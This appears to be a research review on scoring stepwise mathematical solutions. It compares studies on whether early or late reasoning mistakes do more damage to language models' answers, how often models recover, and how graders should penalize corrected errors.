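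The data have drawbacks. The gap-filling questions can't be used because they have only one step. Language models wrote all the responses, some with deliberately planted errors, so the mistakes may differ from those students make. The overall mark may also just be the sum of the step scores. In one published example, only the third of a solution's seven steps is correct. The expert gave that step 1 mark and the whole solution 1 out of 10. If most of the overall marks work this way, they can show how experts score individual steps but not whether experts would deduct extra for an early mistake.

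## Can a solution recover from a wrong start?

A solution *recovers* if it reaches the correct answer after a mistake. A heavier penalty for early mistakes would make more sense if solutions rarely recovered from them. Solution A doesn't recover, because its solver never goes back to the 235 pens. But many language models now write a long passage of *thinking* before they answer, in which they often check, retract and redo their work.

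### When the first step points to the wrong answer

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the first step of a model's thinking has a disproportionate effect on its answer. Their main test used a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate that larger model. The 7B model wrote 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME problems, and they kept the 38 problems that it solved in some attempts but not all.

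They counted everything before the first "alternatively" as the first step. They then cut the thinking off there, made the model answer immediately, and compared this early answer with the one it gave after thinking in full.

When the early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. The drop was 43% on the problems the model solved least often and 33% on those it solved most often. Across all problems, the correlation between getting the early answer right and getting the final answer right was 0.60.

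However, a wrong early answer doesn't always mean a wrong first step, because the solution may just be unfinished. If someone stopped the correct pens solution at 225 good pens and asked for the profit, a wrong guess would make two correct lines count as a wrong start.

The paper's example of an incorrect first step has this problem. The question asks how many ways there are to colour the 12 edges of a 2 × 2 grid so that each small square has two red sides and two blue ones. The model counts the edges correctly, then considers a graph and drops the idea. The paper lists two mistakes. The first is the assumption that each square has two shared sides and two unshared ones, which is true, and the second is an unnecessary abstraction, which is a matter of style. So the 40% gap probably reflects how far the model had got as well as whether it had gone wrong.

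Liao and colleagues also found that, in all five models they compared, the first step resembled the final conclusion more closely than later steps did. This fits the idea that the first step sets the direction of the solution, but the resemblance doesn't show that either the step or the conclusion is correct.

The opening predicts the result well enough to be useful. In another experiment, models wrote 64 openings of 512 tokens each, a process reward model scored them, and the models continued only the best 16. Averaged over four benchmarks, a majority vote over those 16 scored within about 1 point of a vote over 64 full solutions and used less than 30% of the tokens. Without the selection, 16 solutions did about 2 points worse than 64. This is a good reason to check openings, and would be even if late mistakes ruined just as many answers.

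### A wrong result planted at the start

Liao and colleagues also planted mistakes. They took a model's own correct write-up of a solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the result in the remaining text by 1 or 10. They put this text at the start of the model's thinking, added the word "Alternatively", and let the model continue. For comparison, they did the same with the unaltered result.

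| Model | Accuracy after a correct start, % | Accuracy after a wrong start, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 95.4 | 64.4 | 31.0 |
| R1-distilled 7B | 94.8 | 28.5 | 66.3 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 100 | 85.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 74.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 78.7 | 21.3 |

The planted result lowered accuracy a lot, especially for the 7B model, but the three largest models still reached the right answer in about 75–86% of cases.

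The test also doesn't show what happens when the first line of a solution is wrong, because the planted "first step" was a nearly complete solution. In the paper's example, which is a triangle problem, the planted text is correct until it has found a length of 100/13, and then it gives 100 + 13 as 103. The equivalent for the pens problem would be all six steps of the correct solution, with a profit of £49 instead of £39. A grader would set *k* = 6, and the linear rule would give the smallest possible deduction.

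Liao and colleagues didn't insert the same mistake later in the thinking, so we can't tell whether it did harm because it came at the start or because models tend to accept a finished argument wherever it appears.

### Commitments that later checking doesn't undo

*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies models' own mistakes. It defines a trap as the earliest wrong commitment in a solution, such as a false assumption or an unjustified leap, that severely restricts the reasoning after it. Minor arithmetic slips don't count, so the slip that gave 235 pens probably wouldn't be a trap, but reading "packs of 5" as "5 packs" might be.

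They collected 484 wrong solutions to a selected set of mathematics problems from four open models. A judge model, GLM-4.7, read each solution paragraph by paragraph, with access to the correct answer. It identified the trap, listed later passages that questioned it or tried another approach, and decided whether any of them corrected it. Two people checked 100 of the judge's annotations and agreed with 93%.

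The judge found a trap in 89% of the wrong solutions, from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. A high rate is partly expected, because a solution with a wrong answer must contain at least one mistake that the solver didn't repair. The prompt also told the judge to "identify exactly one trap", although it allowed an empty reply. The 89% doesn't measure how often a wrong commitment leads to a wrong answer, because it leaves out every solution that made one and recovered.

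About 44% of traps came in the first fifth of the solution, more than twice the 20% an even spread would give, but most came later.

To test whether the traps mattered, Chen, Yu and colleagues cut solutions at different points and had the models continue from there. They compared cuts just before the trap with later cuts, made where the model was already checking its work.

| Share of restarts that reached the right answer, % | 4B model | 8B model | 20B model |
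|---|---|---|---|
| Cut before the trap | 13.9 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Cut after the trap, at a self-check | 9.5 | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| Cut at a random point | 4.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 |

Removing the wrong start clearly helped, but more than four in five restarts still failed, so many of these problems were probably too hard for the models anyway.

They then trained a small model to predict where the trap was and how likely the solution was to recover by itself. Their system left promising solutions alone and restarted the others from a point before the predicted trap. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for the 4B model, 4.6 for the 8B model and 1.5 for the 20B model, but fell by 1.4 for the 120B model. The system also wrote about 31% more text than the four ordinary solutions per problem it started from, which may explain some of the gains.

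Restarting at every detected trap lowered the 20B model's average accuracy on four of the benchmarks from 71.5% without restarts to 69.1%, while the selective system raised it to 73.9%. Some of the discarded solutions might have recovered, and others may have contained no trap, since the small model found the exact paragraph only 29% of the time.

A result in an appendix counts against penalizing early mistakes more heavily. When models continued from a point after the trap, they reached the right answer in about 16–20% of cases if the trap was in the first fifth of the solution, but 10–11% if it was in the last fifth. The correlation between the trap's position and the recovery rate was −0.69. Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest that an early trap leaves models more room to reconsider.

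I wouldn't put much weight on this correlation. Its reported *p*-value of 0.026 matches a sample of about ten data points, so it probably compares averages for ten bands of position rather than individual solutions. The early and late traps were also different mistakes on different problems.

### Recovery from slips and from whole wrong solutions

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors, which are closer to the mistake in Solution A. For each problem, they had GPT-5 write a passage of reasoning with an error such as 3 + 4 = 6, then put the passage at the start of the tested model's thinking.

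Three R1-distilled models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of grade-school problems. But in 55–78% of cases, they gave the right answer even though their thinking had ended with the wrong one. In one example, the thinking ended with $20, but the final answer was $18. On harder competition problems, the models silently recovered in 41–59% of cases.

Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error in its thinking. Counting both kinds of recovery, it reached the right answer on 63% of the grade-school problems and 93% of the competition problems.

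The models recovered from their own mistakes much less often than from planted ones. Without planted errors, the 8B model's thinking ended with a wrong result in 17.5% of solutions to grade-school problems, and only about one in nine of those had a right final answer. A model can easily detect a planted error like 3 + 4 = 6, but its own mistakes are more likely to involve something beyond its ability. However, this comparison understates recovery from natural mistakes, because the 17.5% excludes mistakes the model fixed while thinking.

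Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave models much worse starts. They tested R1-distilled models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding. The planted thinking included reasoning from a weaker model that had reached a wrong answer, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and reasoning about a completely unrelated one.

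In the worst case, the planted text reduced accuracy by 92%. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the text was a wrong solution or a full answer to the altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

Planting a full answer to the altered question did more harm than planting only its first 10%, which suggests that a misreading is easier to abandon before the solver has built much on it.

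Both studies planted all their mistakes at the start of the thinking, yet the results ranged from recovery in 93% of cases to a loss of almost all accuracy. The models and problems differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a penalty based only on *k* would treat a small slip and a complete wrong solution the same if both began at step 1.

### Recovery rates differ between tasks

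Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured how often models recovered from their own errors, without inserting any. They used 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some trained to think at length and others ordinary instruction-tuned models. GPT-4o read 15,282 solutions and marked which of seven kinds of reasoning failure each contained. Among solutions with at least one failure, the recovery rate is the share that still had the right answer.

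| Benchmark | Thinking models, % | Instruction-tuned models, % |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 17.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge across subjects) | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 11.1 | 24.5 |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0 | 8.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9 | 33.8 |

Thinking models recovered more than twice as often on three benchmarks, about equally often on two, and less than half as often on LogiQA2. So a penalty that assumes a mistake does a fixed amount of damage would be too harsh for some combinations of model and task and too lenient for others.

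The rates probably overstate recovery. One of the seven failures is a "lucky guess", which the paper defines as a correct answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. Another is skipping necessary steps, which may not introduce any error to recover from.

None of these recovery tests covers the strongest current models. The largest models tested are Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, both open models from 2025. Yang, Lee and colleagues say they couldn't test OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users had no access to those models' thinking, and the same obstacle applies to any model whose thinking is hidden.

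Larger models generally recovered better from the wrong results that Liao and colleagues inserted. But when Yang, Lee and colleagues inserted the beginning of an unrelated solution, their smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as their largest. So it is risky to assume that larger models always recover better.

### How should a corrected mistake be scored?

Solutions sometimes recover, so a grader needs a rule for mistakes that the solver has already fixed. Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the First Error*, show that existing graders often handle these mistakes badly. They tested three process reward models on solutions with correct answers. The models accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions in which every step was right, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those containing a mistake that the solver later corrected.

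The paper's alternative is to mark later steps wrong only while they build on the mistake (*error propagation*). Once a step corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach, labels can return to 1 (*error cessation*).

One of their examples asks which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. At step 5, the model divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. It ranks the runners using the wrong speed, then rechecks the calculation at step 8 and repeats the mistake. It catches the error at step 9 and finishes correctly at step 11. The labels are 1 for steps 1–4, 0 for steps 5–8 and 1 for steps 9–11, for an average of 7/11. The failed check at step 8 gets no credit, which seems right, because questioning a step doesn't necessarily correct it. Yang, Lee and colleagues read 30 failures that followed an unrelated start, and in 29 of them the model had stopped to question itself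 at least once.

The instructions to the judge are slightly stricter than the paper's rule, because a judge following them could also fail a step that continues the solution without a correction or a new idea. Solution A's independent calculation of the cost would pass under the rule but might fail under the instructions.

Labels after the first error also made training more efficient. When a reward model chose the best of 64 solutions, accuracy on MATH-500 was 79.2% if the model was trained on the full labels and 78.0% if it was trained on labels only up to the first error. The difference disappeared when the second model was trained on extra solutions to make up for the missing labels.

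Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from a much stricter rule, under which a solution counts as wrong from its first error onwards. They limit this rule to solutions without backtracking. They sketch an extension to solutions that backtrack but don't test it.

In the extension, a graph holds the claims the solver currently stands by, with links from each claim to the ones it depends on. A claim leaves the graph when the solver retracts it. The grader then estimates the probability that the current graph contains an error. A step makes the solution worse if it raises this probability and better if it lowers it.

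If a grader added up these changes, everything in between would cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(G_t)-f(G_{t-1})\big)=f(G_T)-f(G_0)$$

Here $G_t$ is the graph after step *t*, and $f$ is the estimated probability of an error. The total depends only on the first and last graphs, so a fully corrected mistake would add no net penalty, no matter when it happened.

### The pens with a quick correction

Suppose a solver, C, makes the same slip as A and writes 235 good pens at step 2. At step 3, C writes "wait, 240 − 15 is 225", then finds the packs, revenue, cost and profit correctly. The labels for the seven steps under error cessation are 1 0 1 1 1 1 1.

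The table compares a rule that penalizes every first error with a rule that penalizes only uncorrected ones. Scores are out of 10. Solution A has follow-through labels.

| Score | A, never corrected | C, every first error penalized | C, only uncorrected errors penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of labels, no position penalty | 8.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Average with linear penalty | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
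| Average with HCRS first-error penalty (constant hazard) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Correct opening only | 1.7 | 1.4 | 10 |

If every first error counts, C gets almost no credit for correcting its mistake, and its correct-opening score falls. C's full HCRS process score would also have been higher if it had left the mistake uncorrected. The length deduction takes another 0.8 points from C for writing seven steps instead of six, which leaves it with 3.0, compared with 3.5 for A.

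Penalizing only uncorrected errors avoids this. It suits a grader who cares about how much an error damages later steps, since none of C's later steps depends on the mistake. A grader who cares about ability might still deduct something for the mistake, but catching it is also a sign of ability, and C has shown more ability than A.

A small deduction for the wrong line seems like a reasonable compromise, and averaging the labels already gives that result. The deduction also grows the longer the mistake lasts. If C had noticed the mistake only after reaching a profit of £45, and had then redone the four affected lines, the solution would have ten steps, four of them wrong, and the average would fall from 8.6 to 6.0. The first error would still be at step 2, so *k* would be the same for the quick correction and the slow one.

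The grader also has to decide whether to mark the thinking or only the presented solution. In the silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues found, the thinking contains an uncorrected error but the final answer is right. A grader who reads the thinking would penalize the error, while one who reads only the solution might find nothing wrong.

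## Does the same mistake do more damage early or late?

In the recovery studies, the planted mistakes were mostly at the start, so the results can't show whether later mistakes do more or less harm. Testing this requires *error injection* at several positions. An experimenter plants a known mistake early or late in a correct solution and compares how often the final answer is wrong.

Three studies have made this comparison with different experiments, and they disagree. *ASCoT* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that late mistakes do the most damage, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) finds more damage from early ones. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that an effect of late mistakes can appear simply because the last line of the solution states the answer.

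| | Zhang and colleagues | Jia and Mu | Garcia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistake | one number or operator | one step, with a changed number or operator or a false claim | every suitable step in a third of the solution |
| Position | steps 2, 3 and 4 of 4 | 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | first, middle or last third |
| What the model does next | writes the rest | writes the rest | reads the whole solution and answers |
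| Most damaging position | last step | earliest | last third, if it states the answer |

### The case for late mistakes

Zhang and colleagues started with correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and introduced one error into each. Numeric errors raised or lowered a number by a small fixed amount. Symbolic errors swapped an operator for its opposite, such as + for −. The model then resumed the solution from the changed step.

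In four-step solutions, a numeric error lowered accuracy by 14.64 points at step 2, 29.56 at step 3 and 51.69 at step 4. Zhang and colleagues call this *late-stage fragility*. They suggest that a model often corrects an early mistake as it goes, but later sticks to what it has written.

A simpler explanation for why an error in the last step would do the most damage is that this step contains the answer. In one of the paper's problems, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. Step 1 repeats the 48 clips, step 2 finds 24 for May, and step 3 adds them to get the answer, 72. If an experimenter changes 48 to 49 in step 1, the model can still find the right number in the question. But changing 72 to 73 in step 3 makes the answer itself wrong, and the model has no steps left to fix it.

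This can't explain the whole rise, because errors at step 3 did about twice as much damage as errors at step 2, even though the model still had to write the last step in both cases. But the content of those steps may have differed too, since early steps in short problems often copy figures from the question, while later ones combine them.

### Why the appendix shows almost no rise

The paper's appendix seems to contradict the main result. It lists nearly equal drops of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points for numeric errors at steps 2, 3 and 4.

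An earlier version of the paper explains most of the difference. Its table labels these three results 2/2, 3/3 and 4/4, where the first number is the length of the solution and the second is the step with the error. So all three errors are in the *last* step, and the solutions have two, three and four steps. The accuracies before the error (98.85%, 96.19% and 95.75%) also match the model's accuracy on problems of those lengths.

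The flat figures therefore compare solutions of different lengths, not early and late positions in the same solution, so they are compatible with the steep rise. However, both sets include a numeric error at the last of four steps, and the drops differ, at 61.70 and 51.69 points. A different model or sample might explain that gap.

The symbolic errors in the same table were also all in the last step. The drops they caused, 69.67, 75.77 and 80.80 points, rise as solutions get longer, and the rise could reflect harder problems. This undermines part of the original argument, which cited these drops as evidence that an error does more damage when it comes later.

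### Using position to decide what to check

Zhang and colleagues built a correction method, ASCoT, around late-stage fragility. It gives step *k* of a *K*-step solution the weight

$$I(k) = w_a\, e^{\alpha k/K}$$

where $w_a$ sets the overall size and α sets how fast the weight rises. They fit both to the results of planted errors. The method then calculates a risk score for each step:

$$R(k) = I(k)\,\big(1 - Q(k)\big)$$

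*Q* measures the quality of the step and is zero if the step fails a logic check or contains a wrong calculation. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the model tries to repair the step twice, once with the flawed version in view and once without it. ASCoT keeps the repair with the higher quality score.

An exponential curve through the drops at steps 2 and 4 has an α of about 2.5. It predicts a drop of 27.5 points at step 3, close to the actual 29.56. On the pens problem, the cost mistake at step 5 (Solution B) would get 3.5 times the weight of the mistake in the number of good pens at step 2 (Solution A). With a threshold between those two weights, ASCoT would repair B's £86 but not A's 235 pens, even though a calculator would show that both sums are wrong.

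This kind of rule is reasonable for choosing which steps to check when checks are limited, but a grader that has already located the mistakes doesn't need to choose. The usefulness of a check also depends on both how often steps go wrong and how much damage they do when they go wrong.

In an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system, ASCoT reached 86.9% accuracy on GSM8K with its rising weights and 84.3% without them. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B model scored 86.2%, so the full method added only 0.7 points, and the version without the weights did worse than no method. The weights evidently help ASCoT, but the method also fine-tunes the model on the corrected solutions, so its final accuracy is only indirect evidence of where mistakes do the most damage.

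### The case for early mistakes

Jia and Mu used a wider range of tasks. Their main model, Gemma 2 9B, answered questions from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They kept the correct answers with at least three steps, changed one step, cut the solution off there, and had the model continue.

For GSM8K, they changed a number or an operator. For the other two, they used five kinds of text error, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one or contradicting a fact. One planted step gives the Golgi apparatus, instead of the mitochondria, as the cell's main site of energy production.

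The trend was the opposite of the one in ASCoT:

| Position of planted error | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 33.5% | 27.4% | 22.5% |
| Right answer after an open correction | 29.3% | 27.8% | 23.6% |
| Right answer with no sign of noticing | 37.2% | 44.8% | 53.9% |

The last two rows are much less reliable than the first. When Jia and Mu reworded the judge's instructions, the overall share of right answers with no sign of noticing the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%. The wrong-answer row doesn't depend on whether the judge finds such a sign.

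The trend is also weak evidence about arithmetic errors. Only about a tenth of the 21,238 continuations were for GSM8K, and 3.9% of those had wrong answers, or roughly 85 cases. Almost all the evidence for an early effect comes from text errors in MMLU and BBH. If someone inserts "the answer is clearly B" three-quarters of the way through, the context already contains most of a correct argument, which may make the claim easier to reject. That's a real effect of position, but it isn't obvious that position would affect a miscalculation in the same way.

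### How the number of remaining steps complicates the trend

Early errors may do more damage because the model usually has more steps left in which to build on them. Jia and Mu found that the share of wrong answers rose from 19.7% when one or two steps remained to 41.0% when nine or more remained.

One way to check is to compare cases with a similar number of steps left. With three or four steps left, the rates were 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle errors and 30.6% for late errors. The rate no longer falls steadily from early to late, and it is slightly worse for late errors than for early ones.

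Jia and Mu attribute this reversal to short solutions to hard questions. Difficulty is a plausible factor, because BBH questions in the late group had a rate of 38.1%, compared with 4.8% for GSM8K. But the solutions in that group can't be short, because a solution whose last quarter is three or four steps has about 12 to 16 steps in total. A solution with three or four steps left at the 25% mark has only four or five.

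The problem is arithmetic:

$$\text{step number} + \text{steps left} = \text{length of solution}$$

No statistical adjustment can separate the effects of an error's position, the solution's length and the number of steps left after the error, because any two of these determine the third. If an experimenter moves the error and holds the length constant, the number of steps left changes too. Holding the steps left constant instead requires comparing longer solutions with shorter ones, which tend to belong to different problems.

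### Difficulty matters more than position

Moving the error from 25% to 75% of the way through the reasoning changed the rate of wrong answers by 11 points, but changing the task made a much bigger difference.

| Task | Accuracy without planted errors | Wrong answers after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The same pattern held within MMLU, where the question format and kinds of error were the same throughout. The rate was 7.5% for high-school psychology questions and 53.7% for global facts questions. The model probably knows enough to ignore a bad step on easy questions but has less knowledge to check the step against when a question is near the limit of its ability.

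To separate difficulty from the kind of error, Jia and Mu also planted numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task from BBH and text errors in GSM8K:

| Wrong answers after a planted error | GSM8K | Harder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text error | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The size of a numerical error barely mattered. In the harder task, adding 1 to a number led to wrong answers 68.1% of the time, and doubling it did so 66.4% of the time.

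In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, and whether the error was numerical or text accounted for 0.8%. The regression didn't include the error's position, so it can't show whether difficulty matters more than position. It also treated all text errors as one kind. On MMLU, confidently asserting a wrong answer led to a wrong result 31.0% of the time, while contradicting a fact did so 8.5% of the time. That difference is larger than the overall difference between MMLU and BBH, so the kind of error matters more than the 0.8% suggests.

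The rate for BBH is probably too high as well, because the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample of only 60 cases that two people labelled, the rate was 24% for BBH, 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K. The order of the tasks stays the same, but the gaps are smaller.

The effect also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B got fewer questions right than Gemma to begin with, and planted errors led it to wrong answers 57.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% for Gemma. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was much more resistant, giving wrong answers because of planted errors 5.1% of the time on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BBH. But the errors were planted in the steps it wrote after its thinking, so if the thinking was still in its context, the model could have taken the right result from there.

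### What penalty would the damage justify?

A grader who wants to penalize mistakes for the damage they do could base the penalty on rates like these. The table compares them with the formulas graders use, scaled so that the penalty at step 1 of a four-step solution (25% of the way through) is 1. The ASCoT row comes from an exponential curve drawn through the drops at steps 2 and 4 and extended back to step 1.

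| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCRS first-error penalty, constant hazard | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GeoLaux weights | 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Linear rule | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Damage in Jia and Mu | 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Damage in ASCoT | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

The damage that Jia and Mu measured falls as the error comes later, at about the same rate as the GeoLaux weights. That may be a coincidence, since Fu and colleagues chose those weights for a different reason, and the measured rates come mostly from multiple-choice and logic questions. In the ASCoT figures, later errors do more damage, so all three formulas are wrong to give them less weight.

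### When the last line states the answer

Garcia took finished solutions from GSM8K, where the last line typically states the answer. He corrupted all the suitable steps in the first, middle or last third of each solution by swapping operators, adding 1 to numbers, or exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". A model then read the corrupted solution and had to give the answer.

He also ran the test without the line that stated the answer. A third version used 60 artificial problems whose solutions never had such a line.

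| Accuracy, % | No corruption | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, with answer line | 97.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, answer line removed | 96.0 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| Phi-3-mini, artificial problems | 80.0 | 3.3 | 71.7 | 70.0 |

Late corruption lowered accuracy by 76 points when the solutions included the answer line, but by only 4 points when they didn't. Without that line, the middle third became slightly more sensitive than the end. On competition problems, removing the line reduced the drop for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 63 points to 3. With the line present, the model was mainly copying the answer, so testing only the standard solutions would have wrongly suggested that the last part of the reasoning mattered most.

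Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. Qwen 2.5 3B was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was wrong but the last line gave the correct answer, and only 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the last line gave a wrong answer.

Qwen 2.5 7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question. So a stated answer seems to have a strong effect mainly when the model reads it just before replying.

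Larger models were much less likely to be misled. On the same problems, the 14B version of Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong answer 6% of the time, and the 32B version only 1%. With the answer line removed, the 32B model got at least 98% of the problems right whichever third was corrupt, so position had almost no effect, although these problems may have been too easy for the model.

In the artificial problems, corrupting the first third of the solution reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%. This doesn't justify heavier penalties for early mistakes in general, because Garcia designed these solutions to introduce all the important quantities at the start and refer to them by name afterwards. Changing those quantities therefore removed information that the rest of the solution didn't repeat. He concludes that sensitivity follows the location of the answer text, but the first third of these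 solutions contains inputs rather than answers. A broader explanation that fits both results is that corruption does the most damage where it removes information the model can't get elsewhere.

Removing a line can also have side effects. Garcia sometimes replaced the line with a filler sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5 7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. A more neutral sentence mostly fixed this, but the model's accuracy without corruption was still only 27.3%, versus 60.6% with the standard solutions. Among the 76 problems the model solved in both formats, removing the line reduced the accuracy drop from late corruption from 97.4 points to 10.5.

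### What the designs can explain

The biggest difference is between continuing a solution and reading a finished one. Suppose an experimenter writes 235 good pens at step 2 but leaves the rest of the correct solution in place. Step 3 still divides 225 by 5, and the profit is still £39, so the mistake has no consequences unless the reader recalculates everything. But in Solution A, the solver uses 235 from then on. Garcia's test of early corruption resembles the experimenter's edit, so it can't show how much damage an early mistake does when a solver builds on it.

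A second difference is how directly the errors can affect the final answer. A last-step error in ASCoT can change the answer directly, and excluding such errors would make the late effect smaller. Jia and Mu usually left at least one more step to write after the error, but some of their text errors asserted a wrong answer in the middle of the solution. Llama sometimes treated such a claim as its final answer and stopped. When they planted confident wrong answers in its GSM8K solutions, 97.7% of the continuations were empty for this reason.

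Problem difficulty might explain the opposite trends. At each remaining step, the model could either detect the mistake or build on it. On an easy problem, detection may matter more, so a late mistake would do more damage because fewer steps remain in which to detect it. On a hard problem, the model may be unable to detect the mistake, so the remaining steps would mostly build on it, and an early mistake would do more damage. This would fit the larger effect of late mistakes on GSM8K and of early mistakes on MMLU and BBH.

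That explanation is only a hypothesis. In Jia and Mu's GSM8K results, late errors with three or four steps left led to wrong answers 4.8% of the time, close to the overall rate of 3.9%. So there is little sign in their data of a strong late effect on easy problems. The "thinking trap" study by Chen, Yu and colleagues also found better recovery from early mistakes, but on problems that the tested models often failed.

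Model size may matter partly because it changes how difficult a problem is for the model. A problem that is hard for a 3B model can be easy for a 32B model, which can then solve it despite a bad step or a false answer. If so, an error's position would make little difference for the strongest current models on grade-school problems, and a useful test would need problems near the limit of what they can solve.

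### What remains unexplained

The overall damage on GSM8K differs too much between studies for their designs to explain easily. Zhang and colleagues found drops of about 15 and 30 points for numeric errors at steps 2 and 3 of 4. Jia and Mu made similar changes at similar positions, and the model reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. Neither comparison involves the last step. Different models and instructions for continuing could have contributed, but they would have to explain a four- to eightfold difference.

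The two studies also disagree about which errors are worse. In Zhang and colleagues' study, swapping an operator in the last of four steps caused a drop of 80.80 points, compared with 61.70 for changing a number. In Jia and Mu's, changing a number led to wrong answers 8.6% of the time and swapping an operator only 2.6%. The difference may come from how each study edited the result. Later steps can still use the right number if 240 − 15 = 225 becomes 240 + 15 = 225, but not if it becomes 240 + 15 = 255.

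A third puzzle is that two of Garcia's results are hard to reconcile. Qwen3-8B got every answer right on the standard GSM8K solutions, whichever third of the solution he had corrupted. Yet in a separate test it followed a wrong stated answer 73% of the time, and corrupting the last third should often produce a wrong stated answer too.

The models tested in the three studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and the reasoning models have at most 14 billion. We therefore can't tell from their results how a mistake's position affects the long reasoning of today's leading models.

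### What would a decisive experiment look like?

The experiment would need to move the same mistake without changing what depends on it. The pens problem allows this, since only the profit depends on the cost. An experimenter could plant B's £86 at step 5, or move the cost calculation to step 1 and plant the £86 there. The model would then write the remaining steps.

If the early version led to more wrong profits, position would matter even when the mistake and the step that depends on it are the same. If the two versions did equal damage, a penalty based on *k* would need some other justification. The experimenter could then test dependence separately by comparing a planted mistake that one later step uses with another, at the same step number, that several later steps use.

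Moving the mistake still changes the number of steps left after it. To separate the effect of position from the effect of steps left, the experimenter could add correct lines that contribute nothing, such as restatements of the question. Adding three of these lines before the mistake makes it come later without changing the number of steps left or the difficulty of the problem. If the model must instead write the three lines after the mistake, the number of steps left changes but the position doesn't. Solutions would still vary in length, but no longer because some problems are harder than others.

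Garcia proposes three checks for studies of this kind, and they would be useful here too:

1. Test whether the model can answer from the question alone. If it can, a mistake in the solution may have no effect because the model ignores the solution.
2. Record where the solution states its answer.
3. Test early, middle and late positions, even if only one is of interest.

The experiment would also need an unaltered version of each solution, cut at the same points, to measure how often the model fails without a planted mistake. The planted step should be internally consistent, so that a wrong calculation leads to a wrong result. Errors in the final answer should be categorized separately from errors in earlier steps.

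The experiment should use problems that range from easy to hard for each model, and compare error positions within the same problem. Free-form answers would be better than multiple choice, where a model can recover by guessing. For reasoning models, the experimenter should plant the mistake in the thinking and sample several continuations. A second set of tests could use the models' own mistakes, because planted arithmetic slips are often easier to notice.

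Larger effects need smaller samples to detect. If the cases are independent, about 260 planted mistakes at each position would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 33.5% and 22.5% wrong answers. Detecting a difference of three percentage points would take about 3,300 at each position, although comparing positions within the same problem should reduce both numbers.

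## How much does the score depend on how steps are counted and errors located?

Filler lines are useful in an experiment, but in grading they let a solver reduce the penalty for a mistake by adding correct lines before it. The penalty also depends on a judge identifying the step where the error occurs, which judges often fail to do.

### Four lines instead of one

Suppose Solution A's solver splits step 1 into four correct steps: the shop buys 12 boxes, each box holds 20 pens, the total is 12 × 20, and that makes 240. The error that gives 235 good pens then moves from step 2 of 6 to step 5 of 9, although the reasoning is the same.

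| | A, 6 steps | A, 9 steps | B, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Average with linear penalty, out of 10 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| GeoLaux score | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Correct opening | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

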